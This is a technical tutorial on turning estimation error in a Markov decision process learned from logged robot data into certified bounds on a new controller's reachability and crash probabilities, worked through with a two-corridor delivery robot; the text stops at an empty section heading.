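# Propagating transition-estimation error into reachability bounds for a newly synthesized controller

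## Checking a new controller on a model learned from old logs

Probabilistic model checking methods compute how likely a system with random behaviour is to finish a task or enter a dangerous state. An engineer describes the system as a Markov model, a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them, and an algorithm computes this likelihood from the model. Early applications were fixed designs such as randomised algorithms and communication protocols. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) describe a recent shift, most apparent in robotics, towards synthesis, where the algorithm also constructs the rule that makes the system's choices.

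The programmer of a protocol specifies its probabilities, such as one half for a fair coin flip, but engineers have to estimate the probability that a robot gets stuck in a busy corridor from records of past operation. Those records come from whatever controller was steering the robot at the time. Engineers use them to build a learned model, on which they check or construct a different controller. They want a certificate, which is a bound on the new controller's probability of success or failure in the real system that holds with a stated confidence. Every estimated probability is somewhat wrong, more so where the logs contain little data, and the new controller may spend most of its time in those situations.

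*The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes mobile robots that used this scheme while working for a combined 104 days in an office building and a care home. Each time a robot drove along an edge of its map, the software logged how long the trip took and whether it succeeded. The software then built a Markov model from the logs and solved it for a new routing rule that preferred quick edges with a high success rate. As a result, the robots avoided places where they had failed before and stopped collecting data about them.

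### The model and the probability in question

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state and, for each state s and action a, a probability distribution P(· | s, a) over the next state. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid of six cells. If the robot chooses to go east from one of these cells, it reaches the next cell with probability 0.6 and stays in place with probability 0.4.

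A controller is a rule that picks an action in each state. It is also called a strategy, policy or scheduler (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*). Once the controller is fixed, no choices remain, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain and every event in a run has a definite probability.

The reachability probability is the probability that a run enters a set of states B, which may be a goal or a danger, either within a horizon of H steps or at any time. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses the standard terms for these cases, bounded and unbounded reachability. If B is the unsafe set, the safety probability is one minus the probability of reaching B, as Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) explain in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*. An upper bound on the probability of reaching B therefore gives a lower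 bound on the probability of staying safe.

For a finite horizon the probability follows from a short recursion. Write V(s, h) for the probability that controller π enters B from state s with h steps left. Then

V(s, 0) = 1 if s is in B, and 0 otherwise;

V(s, h) = 1 if s is in B, and otherwise Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′, h − 1), summed over all next states s′.

With no steps left, the probability of reaching the target is 1 if the run has arrived and 0 if it has not. With h steps left, it is the average of the probabilities with h − 1 steps left at the possible next states, weighted by how likely each state is. Laurenti and Lahijanian give this equation with the time index running backwards from H. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the corresponding equation for the probability of staying safe. It sends every failure into a single absorbing state, which a run never leaves,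 so a run has failed at some point exactly when it is in that state now. After H rounds, the recursion gives the exact probability for the given model.

Without a time limit, the step counter disappears and the equation becomes V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′) outside B, which can have more than one solution. For example, if a state outside B leads back to itself with probability 1, the equation reduces to V(s) = V(s). Every number satisfies this, although the true probability of reaching B from that state is 0. The correct solution is the smallest non-negative one, as Brázdil and colleagues state for the reachability value. Sampling has a related difficulty with unbounded reachability. In *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) point out that a simulation has to stop somewhere, and that any conclusion about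 what would have happened afterwards needs justification beyond the simulated run.

### What the logs supply

The logging policy is the rule that chose the actions while the data were recorded. The term comes from off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one decision rule to estimate how well another would do. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study its simplest form, in which a recommender system makes one choice and sees the result at once, with no sequence of states. Even there, the logging policy can greatly change how much data is needed. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 observations from a logging policy aimed at the promising items gave an estimate as accurate as 100,000 from one that chose uniformly at random. For sequential decisions, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*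 (2026) lists several estimators of the new rule's value over a finite horizon. One of them fits a transition model and evaluates the rule in it, as model checking does.

Fitting the model is a matter of counting. The visit count n(s, a) is the number of times the logs contain action a taken in state s, and n(s, a, s′) is the number of those times on which the next state was s′. The learned model has the same states and actions as the true MDP, with the observed frequencies as its transition probabilities:

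P̂(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a).

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same construction. Given a fixed dataset from a baseline controller and a known set of unsafe states, they want a new controller that is safe with high probability, without testing in the real environment. They note that the learned model omits the uncertainty in its estimates. One success in two attempts and 500 in 1,000 both enter the model as 0.5. If an action never appears in the logs, the formula divides zero by zero. In that case, *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) lets each of the action's transition probabilities range from 0 to 1.

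The expected visits to a state-action pair are the average number of times a controller takes action a in state s during one run. They resemble the visit count, but the visit count is tallied from logs and grows as logging continues, whereas expected visits can be calculated from a controller and a known model without any data. *Accurately Computing Expected Visiting Times and Stationary Distributions in Markov Chains* (Mertens, Katoen and colleagues, 2024) computes the corresponding figure for each state of a Markov chain from a system of linear equations. The expected visits to a state equal the probability of starting there plus the sum, over all states that can lead to it, of the expected visits to each one times the probability of the transition. If runs have no time limit, the figure is finite for states that a run eventually leaves for good and infinite for reachable states to which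 it keeps returning. A controller acts at most H times over a horizon of H steps, so the expected visits to all pairs together cannot exceed H.

### A delivery robot with two corridors

Suppose, for example, that a delivery robot starts each leg of its work at a junction J and takes either the main corridor M or the side corridor S. Each leg ends either back at J or in a crash, which ends the mission. The MDP therefore has two states, J and an absorbing crash state, and two actions at J.

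The logs contain 10,000 legs. After each crash, somebody repaired the robot and returned it to J, so the data come from many separate runs.

| Corridor | Legs in the logs | Crashes | Crash probability per leg in the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 9,900 | 99 | 0.01 |
| S | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The next mission is ten legs long, so H = 10, and B contains only the crash state. For a controller that always uses M, the recursion at the junction is V(J, h) = 0.01 + 0.99 · V(J, h − 1), because the robot either crashes on this leg or returns to J with one leg fewer to go. Starting from V(J, 0) = 0, the values are 0.01 for one leg, 0.0199 for two, 0.0297 for three, and 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096, for ten. For a controller that always uses S, the value is always 0. An optimizer that treated the learned model as exact would therefore choose S.

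The expected visits show how far this choice departs from the logged behaviour. In the learned model, the always-M controller starts about 9.6 legs in M per mission, because a crash cuts some missions short of ten legs. The always-S controller starts ten legs in S. The logging policy sent the robot into S on one leg in a hundred, so it would have used S about once in every ten missions of the same length.

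### What the calculation takes for granted

The recursion assumes that the state is fully observed, meaning that the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) makes the same assumption for a system that learns its model while it operates, with a robot on unknown terrain as the example. The assumption would fail if a human dispatcher had sent the robot into S only when the corridor was visibly empty and the logs did not record crowding. The hundred clean legs would then describe only an empty S, but the always-S controller would also enter S when it was crowded. More data of the same kind would not correct the estimate; crowding would have to become part of the state. Douglas and colleagues rule out this problem by using a logging policy that randomises its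 choices based only on the recorded context.

The analysis also requires the dynamics to stay the same throughout, so a corridor has the same crash probability on the first logged leg, the last, and the coming mission. In real buildings the dynamics vary, and Hawes and colleagues gave their robots success probabilities and travel times that depended on the time of travel. An engineer can restore the assumption by adding the hour to the state, but the same 100 legs in S are then spread over many more states, leaving fewer legs for each estimate.

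Finally, the number of states at the junction is finite, so neither the recursion nor the counting requires a finite approximation. Laurenti and Lahijanian treat systems whose state is a point in continuous space. The recursion would then need a separate calculation at uncountably many points, and one way to avoid this is to approximate the system by a finite model. Counting needs a similar approximation, because a robot almost never returns to exactly the same coordinates and the visit counts would rarely exceed one.

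### How far to trust the zero, and for how many legs

Even if all of these assumptions hold, the estimate of 0 for corridor S is doubtful. If S were as dangerous as M, the probability of a hundred legs without a crash would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If S were twice as dangerous, the probability would still be about 0.13. The logs are therefore compatible with S being more dangerous than M, but the learned model doesn't represent that possibility. A confidence interval would show how large a crash probability is still consistent with the hundred legs.

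More data would help, but no fixed amount can turn the 0 into a proof that S never crashes. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) prove a closely related result in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, where the question is whether samples can confirm that a given controller reaches its goal with probability 1. In their construction, the system stays in one state until it moves to the goal, which it does with a small probability ε at each step. Until that transition appears in the data, the observations look the same as those from a system without it. The number of samples needed to see it grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no sample size that depends only on the size of the MDP and the desired confidence is enough. The side corridor has the same structure, with a crash in place of the goal. But the certificate needed here only has to show that crashes in S are no more frequent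 than some stated rate, and a hundred clean legs are evidence for that.

The other open question is how the answer changes with the number of legs. The last column of the following table is for the case where S actually crashes once in 1,000 legs on average. At that rate, a hundred logged legs would show no crash about nine times out of ten.

| Legs in the mission | Always M, learned model | Always S, learned model | Always S, if the true rate is 0.001 |
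|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.99996 | 0 | 0.63 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An error of 0.001 in the crash probability for a single leg grows to about 0.01 over the planned mission. Over a thousand legs, the same error is the difference between no risk and a crash that is more likely than not. With no limit on the number of legs, the learned model's crash probability is off by 1, the largest error possible. The last row illustrates a general problem. Jang and colleagues observe that the probability of staying safe forever is typically zero unless a controller can make the system safe with certainty, so the result for an unlimited mission depends on whether the true per-leg crash probability is exactly 0 or merely small.

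## From visit counts to an error radius for each state

The hundred clean legs in corridor S are consistent with a range of crash probabilities, which statistical inequalities can limit. The engineer first chooses a confidence budget δ, the acceptable probability that at least one limit is wrong. A budget of δ = 0.05 gives 95% confidence, meaning that if the engineer repeated the logging and calculation many times, all the limits would be correct in at least 95% of the repetitions.

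The result for each state-action pair is an error radius e(s, a), a high-confidence upper bound on the total variation distance between the learned and true next-state distributions. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each next state. A leg of the delivery robot's trip has only two outcomes, crashing or returning to J, so the errors in their probabilities are equal and opposite, and the total variation distance is the absolute error in the crash probability.

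### Hoeffding's inequality for one transition

Take one possible next state, such as the crash state, and write down a 1 for each visit that led there and a 0 for each visit that did not. The average of these numbers is the observed frequency P̂. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent draws lies from the true probability P. As Maurer and Pontil (2009) state it in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, the true probability exceeds the average by more than √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) with probability at most δ. Swapping the zeros and ones gives the same limit in the other direction. With half of the budget for each direction,

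|P̂ − P| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The visit count matters much more here than the confidence level. Halving the radius takes four times as many visits, whereas going from 95% to 99.9% confidence widens it by only 44%.

### Splitting the budget over state-action pairs

A certificate for a whole task relies on many estimates, so all their intervals must be correct at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities, even if the errors are dependent. With N state-action pairs, we can therefore keep the overall error probability at or below δ by allowing each pair an error probability of δ/N.

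The robot has two pairs, so each receives 0.025. Hoeffding's formula gives a radius of √(ln(80) / 19,800) ≈ 0.015 for the 9,900 legs in M and √(ln(80) / 200) ≈ 0.148 for the 100 legs in S. The crash probability therefore lies between 0 and 0.025 in M, and between 0 and 0.148 in S.

The number of pairs affects the radius only through a logarithm. In a model with 10,000 pairs, a pair with 100 visits would have a radius of 0.254, less than twice the radius in the two-pair model. The pairs' shares of the error budget don't have to be equal, but the engineer has to fix them before looking at the data. If always-S had been the only candidate from the start, the whole budget could have gone to S. An engineer who uses the logs to choose a controller doesn't know in advance which actions it will take, so every pair needs an interval.

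Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) allow each pair a slightly larger error probability in *What Are the Odds?*, a paper on estimating MDP transition probabilities from samples. If the errors at different pairs are independent, this probability can be 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N), which is 0.0253 for the robot. The gain is tiny, and the union bound doesn't require independence. In real logs, independence can fail because the number of visits to one pair can depend on what happened at another.

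### Actions with many possible outcomes

If an action has k possible next states, the error radius has to cover the whole distribution. Meggendorfer and colleagues give a standard bound on the sum of absolute differences, and half of it is

e(s, a) = √( ln((2^k − 2)/δ) / (2n) ).

The term 2^k − 2 comes from another union bound. The total variation distance equals the largest difference P̂ − P over all groups of next states. Of the 2^k groups, the empty group and the group of all next states never have an error. Applying the one-sided Hoeffding inequality to each of the others, with an equal share of δ, gives the formula. For k = 2 it reduces to the two-sided formula for a single transition. For large k the radius grows roughly with the square root of k. With 100 visits and δ = 0.025, the radius is 0.148 for two next states and 0.230 for ten.

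Alternatively, each transition can have its own interval. With ten next states, each interval would have a Hoeffding radius of 0.183, which is a tighter bound on any single probability than 0.230. But the errors can add up, and the total variation distance, which is half their sum, could be as large as 0.91. Which method is better depends on whether the later calculation uses the individual probabilities or the total variation distance. Meggendorfer and colleagues use separate intervals, and mention earlier work that rewrites the model so that each state-action pair has only two next states.

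### Intervals for rare crashes

Hoeffding's radius is the same whether 0 or 50 of 100 legs end in a crash, because it has to be wide enough for a true probability of one half, where chance variation is greatest. An outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at one half but 0.0099 at 0.01, so an interval that uses the variance can be much narrower for rare events.

The engineer doesn't know the true variance, but Maurer and Pontil replace it with the sample variance V, computed from the same data. Their empirical Bernstein bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability exceeds the observed frequency by at most

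√( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The 2 inside the logarithm comes from a union bound over two possible failures, one in the variance estimate and one in the mean estimate, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains. A two-sided interval has a third possible failure, so Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) use ln(3/δ) in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. When every observation is the same, V is 0 and only the second term remains. That term shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, but its constant is large, so with fewer than about 60 clean legs the two-sided version would be wider than Hoeffding's interval.

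The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids such approximations by using the binomial distribution, the exact distribution of the number of crashes in n independent legs. Its upper limit is the crash probability at which a result with as few crashes as the observed one, or fewer, would have probability δ/2. The lower limit works the same way for as many crashes or more. With no crashes in n legs, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit solves (1 − p)^n = δ/2, so

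p = 1 − (δ/2)^(1/n).

For S this is 1 − 0.0125^(1/100), or about 0.043. The following table uses a budget of 0.025 for each corridor.

| Method | Crash probability in M | Crash probability in S |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 to 0.0249 | 0 to 0.148 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.0058 to 0.0142 | 0 to 0.113 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.0079 to 0.0125 | 0 to 0.043 |

If the true crash probability were 0.148, a hundred clean legs would occur about once in nine million attempts. Hoeffding's interval still includes that value because the inequality doesn't account for how unlikely a clean record would be. The robot would need about 1,200 clean legs to bring the interval's upper limit for S down to 0.043.

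Kueffner and colleagues define the Clopper-Pearson interval as [0, 1] when there are no successes or no failures. Only one of the two limits is undefined in that case, so an implementation that replaces both would discard all the information from the hundred legs about S.

The exact method saves data even for common events. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 samples with Hoeffding's bound and at most 9,701 with Clopper-Pearson. They also list popular intervals that are wrong more often than their stated confidence allows. One is the textbook interval based on the normal distribution, which would have zero width for S, as if the estimate of 0 were certain. Another is the Wilson interval with continuity correction, which Meggendorfer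 and colleagues recommend alongside Clopper-Pearson. Its coverage can fall short at high confidence levels when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. A rare crash in a model with many state-action pairs meets both conditions, so Clopper-Pearson is the safer choice.

### Visit counts are random

All of these formulas assume that n was fixed before the first observation. The limit of 0.043 is valid if the schedule called for exactly 100 legs in S. In most logs, though, the visit count depends on where the runs went, and sometimes on their outcomes. If staff closed S after its first crash, for example, the number of legs would depend on when that crash occurred. The STRANDS robots similarly affected their own data when they began to avoid places where they had failed.

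Because the next state depends only on the current state and action, the outcomes at one state-action pair, listed in order, are still independent draws. The only complication is that the length of the list is random. A simple remedy is to make the interval valid for every possible length at once. *Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains* (Banerjee, Honnappa and Rao, 2024) bounds the probability of a large estimation error in a fixed log, and the bound includes an extra factor of m, the number of steps in the log. For the robot, dividing the budget for S by 10,000 raises the Clopper-Pearson limit from 0.043 to 0.127.

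Banerjee and colleagues also study how long a log must be to visit every state-action pair enough times. They assume that the expected time until the next visit to any pair never exceeds T, whatever has happened so far. Each pair's expected number of visits in a log of m steps is then more than m/T − 1. T must be larger than half the number of pairs, because all pairs share the same m steps. The influence of past events on later behaviour must also fade for the actual counts to stay near their expected values. If it fades exponentially fast, the required log length grows roughly as S²A, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. Under a weaker condition, it grows as S²A².

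These results help with planning data collection. Once a log exists, the engineer can read the visit counts from it, and a small count gives a wide interval. If the logging policy never takes some action, no finite T exists, and more logging under the same policy will not help.

### Checking again as data arrive

Suppose the engineer calculates a certificate, finds it too loose, and keeps adding a week of logs and recalculating with the same δ until the result is tight enough. Each interval has the stated confidence at a sample size chosen in advance, but here the data determine which interval is final. Kueffner and colleagues show that this breaks the guarantee, and they find the error in the correctness proofs of most earlier methods that alternate between sampling and checking.

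Their counterexample has two steps. From the initial state, the system moves to a middle state with unknown probability p and otherwise to a dead end. From the middle state it always moves to the goal, so the true reachability probability is p. The procedure keeps collecting data about the first step but collects so little about the second that the second step's interval remains [0, 1]. Multiplying the two intervals gives a range from 0 to U, where U is the upper limit for the first step. If the procedure stops when this range becomes narrower than p, it stops exactly when U drops below the true value, so the final certificate is always wrong.

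The procedure is also certain to stop. After t observations, the average typically differs from the true probability by an amount proportional to 1/√t, and the interval shrinks at the same rate. But by the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest deviations shrink slightly more slowly, by a factor that grows like √(ln ln t), so one of them eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√t.

The counterexample uses a deliberately awkward target precision and sampling rule. Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative that Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case in which existing implementations using it failed reliably. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval is less conservative. Budde and colleagues calculated how often it contains the true probability when a program checks it after every sample and stops at a half-width of 0.05. For some true probabilities, the coverage was below the stated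 90%.

An engineer can keep the guarantee by dividing δ among the checks. Ashok and colleagues halve the share at each check, so the shares sum to δ. These shares shrink so quickly that, if the checks are evenly spaced, the width of the confidence intervals never converges to zero. Making the i-th share proportional to 1/i² instead lets the width converge to zero.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that are all correct together with probability at least 1 − δ. One of the constructions that Kueffner and colleagues use compares each candidate crash probability q with a forecaster that starts with no preference among crash probabilities and updates after every leg. After n clean legs, the forecaster has assigned probability 1/(n + 1) to the observed record, while q assigns it (1 − q)^n. If q is the true value, the ratio of the first number to the second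 has an expected value of 1 at every stage, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The engineer can therefore discard every q for which the ratio has reached 1/δ. With no crashes, the upper limit is

1 − (δ/(n + 1))^(1/n).

For S, with a budget of 0.025, this radius is about 0.080. The interval for M becomes roughly 0.006 to 0.015. The limits hold for all sample sizes together, so they also hold for a random visit count. The radius of 0.080 is considerably smaller than the 0.127 from dividing the budget by the length of the log. An engineer who knows that the schedule fixed the number of legs and checks only once can use 0.043.

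### Transitions that the logs never show

The interval for S accounts for crashes because the engineer listed the crash state as a possible outcome. The robot might also get locked behind a door that closes at night, and perhaps nobody thought of that.

The engineer can allow for this in the error radius by setting k to the number of all states in the model, which widens the bound. Under the fixed-schedule interval for S, the return to J has a probability of at least 0.957, so all other outcomes together have a probability of at most 0.043. To rule out a transition entirely, the engineer needs to either know the support (the set of next states with positive probability) or assume a smallest positive probability p_min for every transition in the model. Kueffner and colleagues note that without either assumption, finite data generally cannot give a guarantee for reachability without a time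 limit.

With p_min, the engineer can rule out further next states once the lower limits for the observed ones add up to more than 1 − p_min. If p_min were 0.05, the lower limit of 0.957 would rule out every other outcome in S, including a crash. A hundred clean legs would then prove that S is perfectly safe, but only because of the assumed p_min. If p_min were 0.01, the same data would not rule out a crash. Ashok and colleagues calculate that ln(δ)/ln(1 − p_min) visits are enough to notice a transition out of a set of states, which is 368 visits for p_min = 0.01 and a budget of δ = 0.025.

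Crashes can be arbitrarily rare, so a value for p_min is hard to defend for the robot. A list of possible outcomes based on the building and the robot's design is more plausible, although it can be incomplete. Knowing the support also tightens the bounds considerably in practice. Ashok and colleagues ran their algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmark problems, once given only p_min and once also given the number of next states for each action. The gap between the upper and lower bounds on the reachability probability for a model of a wireless network protocol was 0.87 with p_min alone and 0 with the number of next states added. For a consensus protocol, the gaps were 0.17 and 0.009.

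### How much data better statistics save

Meggendorfer and colleagues measured how many samples can be saved by using better intervals and making better use of the model's structure. Their baseline split the budget equally over all transitions and applied Hoeffding's inequality to each. Replacing Hoeffding with Clopper-Pearson reduced the number of samples needed for a given precision by a factor of 1.28 on average. This is much smaller than the factor of about 12 for corridor S because they calculated the worst case, an observed frequency of one half.

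Most of the savings came from not estimating probabilities that have no effect on the result. For example, if every path from a state leads to the goal, the probabilities along the way need no share of the budget. To test all their improvements together, the researchers drew a fixed set of samples for each of nine benchmark problems and recorded the baseline's precision. They then looked for the smallest part of the same data with which their methods were at least as precise. The savings ranged from a factor of 2 to 134 and exceeded 10 in six of the nine problems. In a Pac-Man model with a crash as the target, their methods needed 99 samples instead of 1,560.

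The better intervals work on any fixed log. So does leaving out irrelevant probabilities, provided that the engineer knows the support. Two of the other improvements need more care:

- One treats a group of states as a single step and estimates only where the system leaves it. The log then has to contain runs in which the logging policy happened to take the new controller's actions throughout the group.
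- Another merges states between which some controller can move with certainty. This preserves the best achievable reachability probability, but a particular controller may have different probabilities from each of those states.

The combined test also used the Wilson interval, whose coverage is doubtful for rare events, although Clopper-Pearson needed almost the same number of samples. The test data came from uniform sampling, but logs usually have very uneven visit counts, so the savings with logs could be quite different.

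Kueffner and colleagues report an average 50-fold reduction in the number of samples, but in a setting where the algorithm chooses which actions to sample next. They compared 20 methods on benchmark MDPs, repeating each experiment ten times and counting the samples needed to reach a required precision. On average, the earlier method of Ashok and colleagues needed 50 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while Kueffner and colleagues' own best method needed 1.3 times as many. They reimplemented the earlier method because its original code did not divide the confidence budget properly.

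Much of this gain depends on collecting new data. Kueffner and colleagues suspect that their methods do well because the intervals improve after every sample, which directs later sampling to the states that matter. In the older scheme of separate sampling and checking phases, replacing Hoeffding with Clopper-Pearson lowered the average score only from 22 to 19 times that of the best method. With a fixed log, we can't choose what to sample next, so the factor of 50 is a poor guide to how much tighter the log's certificate could become.

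One of their methods could still help with a fixed log when actions have many possible outcomes. It tests whole next-state distributions and directly bounds the average value of the next state, so it doesn't need a separate interval for each transition. In tests on single distributions with up to 50 next states, it was sometimes more precise than Clopper-Pearson intervals that were valid at only one sample size.

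## The simulation lemma for reachability probabilities

An error radius bounds the learned model's error on a single step. A certificate requires a bound for a whole run of up to H steps by the new controller, each relying on an estimated distribution. A simulation lemma provides this by bounding the difference in a controller's value between two models in terms of the difference in their transition probabilities. Here the value is V, the probability of reaching B.

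P and V belong to the true system, P̂ and V̂ belong to the learned model, and both use the same controller π. A run starts in state s₀ and ends when it enters B.

### Replacing the model one step at a time

Suppose a run follows the learned model for its first t steps and the true model for the remaining H − t steps. It reaches B with probability V(s₀, H) when t = 0 and V̂(s₀, H) when t = H. The difference between these two probabilities is therefore the sum of the H changes in the probability as t increases from 0 to H one step at a time.

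Each change is easy to calculate because it affects only one step. Before that step, the run follows the learned model, so it is in state s at time t, without having entered B, with some probability p̂ₜ(s). The next step uses P before the change and P̂ after it. From then on, the run follows the true model with H − t − 1 steps left, so its probability of reaching B from the next state s′ is V(s′, H − t − 1). Adding up the changes gives

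V̂(s₀, H) − V(s₀, H) = Σₜ Σₛ p̂ₜ(s) · Σₛ′ [P̂(s′ | s, π(s)) − P(s′ | s, π(s))] · V(s′, H − t − 1),

where t runs from 0 to H − 1 and s runs over the states outside B. This equation is exact, however large the errors are. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) proves a more general form, which also allows the two models to have different rewards, by induction over the number of steps left.

For the delivery robot, the equation reduces to school algebra. Let c be the true crash probability per leg in the chosen corridor and ĉ the learned one. The run is still at the junction after t legs with probability (1 − ĉ)ᵗ in the learned model. The one-step error moves a probability of ĉ − c from the junction to the crash state, which raises the probability of reaching B by (1 − c)⁹⁻ᵗ for each unit moved. Over ten legs the identity becomes

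(1 − c)¹⁰ − (1 − ĉ)¹⁰ = (ĉ − c) · Σₜ (1 − ĉ)ᵗ (1 − c)⁹⁻ᵗ,

the usual factorisation of a difference of powers. If M's true crash probability were 0.012 instead of the learned 0.01, both sides would be −0.018. The learned model would give a crash probability of 0.096 for the mission when the true figure is 0.114.

### Which version the logs can supply

The replacement also works in the opposite order, with the true model for the first t steps and the learned model for the rest. The result is

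V̂(s₀, H) − V(s₀, H) = Σₜ Σₛ pₜ(s) · Σₛ′ [P̂(s′ | s, π(s)) − P(s′ | s, π(s))] · V̂(s′, H − t − 1),

where pₜ(s) is the probability that the run is in s at time t in the true system. *Optimism in Face of a Context* (2022) proves both versions and calls them well known. Authors choose between them according to what they need. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, uses the visits in the true system, whereas *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses the visits in the learned model.

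The version with learned-model visits is the useful one for a certificate because the engineer can calculate p̂ₜ by starting with probability 1 at s₀ and repeatedly multiplying by the learned transition probabilities. The true values V are unknown, but they lie between 0 and 1 because they are probabilities.

In the version with true visits, the engineer knows V̂ but would have to run the new controller in the real system to find the visit probabilities pₜ. In general, we know only that these add up to at most 1 at each time. To get a safe bound, the engineer would therefore have to assume that the real run spends all its time in the state with the largest error radius.

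Using the learned model's visits means that states it never reaches under the new controller need no error radius. Suppose the real robot could roll from the junction into a basement that the logs never show. The one-step error at the junction includes the probability of this transition, provided that the radius covers every state in the model. Whatever happens in the basement afterwards is part of V, which cannot exceed 1.

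### Expected visits times error radius

To get a bound from the identity, we bound how much a one-step error can change the average of V. The total variation distance is the amount of probability we would have to move between next states to turn P into P̂. Moving probability m from one state to another changes the average by at most m, because the values of V are probabilities and differ by at most 1. The inner sum in the identity is therefore at most e(s, π(s)) in absolute value. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency in Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same step to analyze a learning algorithm, keeping the value of the remaining run in the identity and then bounding it by 1.

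Adding the visit probabilities over time gives the expected visits to each state-action pair. If d̂(s, a) is this number in the learned model, counted until the run enters B, then

|V̂(s₀, H) − V(s₀, H)| ≤ Σ d̂(s, a) · e(s, a),

with the sum over all pairs outside B. A pair with a large radius does little harm if the new controller rarely uses it, and a pair with a small radius can matter if the controller uses it at every step. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) gives a bound of this form for rewards, with a separate error limit for each state, and shows that it is tight for the information it uses.

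Because the expected visits add up to at most H, replacing every radius by the largest one gives a simpler bound:

|V̂(s₀, H) − V(s₀, H)| ≤ H · max e(s, a).

The maximum only has to cover pairs that the controller can reach in the learned model. This uniform bound helps an engineer decide how much data to collect before knowing how often the controller will visit each pair. For an existing log, the visit-weighted bound is at least as tight and takes little more work.

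### The ten-leg mission

Multiplying each controller's expected visits in the learned model by the radii gives the following bounds on the error in the mission's crash probability. Each corridor again has a budget of 0.025.

| Corridor | Expected visits | Hoeffding radius | Error bound | Clopper-Pearson radius | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 9.56 | 0.0149 | 0.14 | 0.0025 | 0.024 |
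| S | 10 | 0.148 | 1.48 | 0.043 | 0.43 |

With Hoeffding's radius, the crash probability for M is at most 0.096 + 0.14, or about 0.24. For S the bound is 0 + 1.48, which is uninformative because it exceeds 1. Clopper-Pearson intervals reduce the bounds to about 0.12 for M and 0.43 for S, assuming the schedule fixed the number of legs in each corridor. The confidence sequence, which also allows a random number of legs, gives a bound of 0.80 for S.

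Most of the slack for M comes from Hoeffding's radius. If the true crash probability were 0.012, the one-step error would be 0.002, less than a seventh of the radius. With that error multiplied by the expected visits, the lemma's bound would be 0.0191. The actual error over the mission would be 0.0181, only about 5% less.

The always-S bound also reaches 1.48 because the calculation adds the full error for every leg, as if each leg could misplace the same probability again. Lobel and Parr, in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show how to avoid this double counting and keep the bound below 1.

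### Where the confidence comes from

The derivation makes no probabilistic assumptions about the data. The identity holds for any two transition models, and the bound holds whenever each radius is at least as large as the actual distance at that pair. The certificate's confidence level therefore depends only on the radii. If all the radii are simultaneously correct with probability at least 1 − δ, the certificate is correct with at least that probability.

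A longer mission therefore widens the error bound but leaves the confidence unchanged. Every leg in M uses the same estimate, so if that estimate's interval is correct, it is correct on every leg. Fu and Topcu, whose work on learning under temporal logic constraints appears below, also note that the confidence over T steps is not (1 − δ)ᵀ.

The same radii also work for every controller at once, including one the engineer chooses after looking at the logs. Jamieson proves such a guarantee for rewards in the University of Washington lecture *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, and notes that the estimates must be accurate for every possible value function, so the data needed for each pair grows with the number of next states.

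If the engineer fixes the controller before seeing the data, the true value V is unknown but fixed, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to its average over the observed next states. The inequality requires only the range of V, not its values. V depends on the number of steps left, so a ten-step task has ten such averages, which share the pair's budget. With 100 visits, a budget of 0.025 and ten possible next states, this gives an error of at most 0.183 per step, compared with 0.230 for the total variation distance.

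Jamieson warns against this shortcut for a controller computed from the same samples. The controller's value function depends on the data, so the values at the observed next states are no longer independent draws of a fixed quantity. The shortcut wouldn't help for the robot anyway, because each leg has only two outcomes.

### One factor of the horizon instead of two

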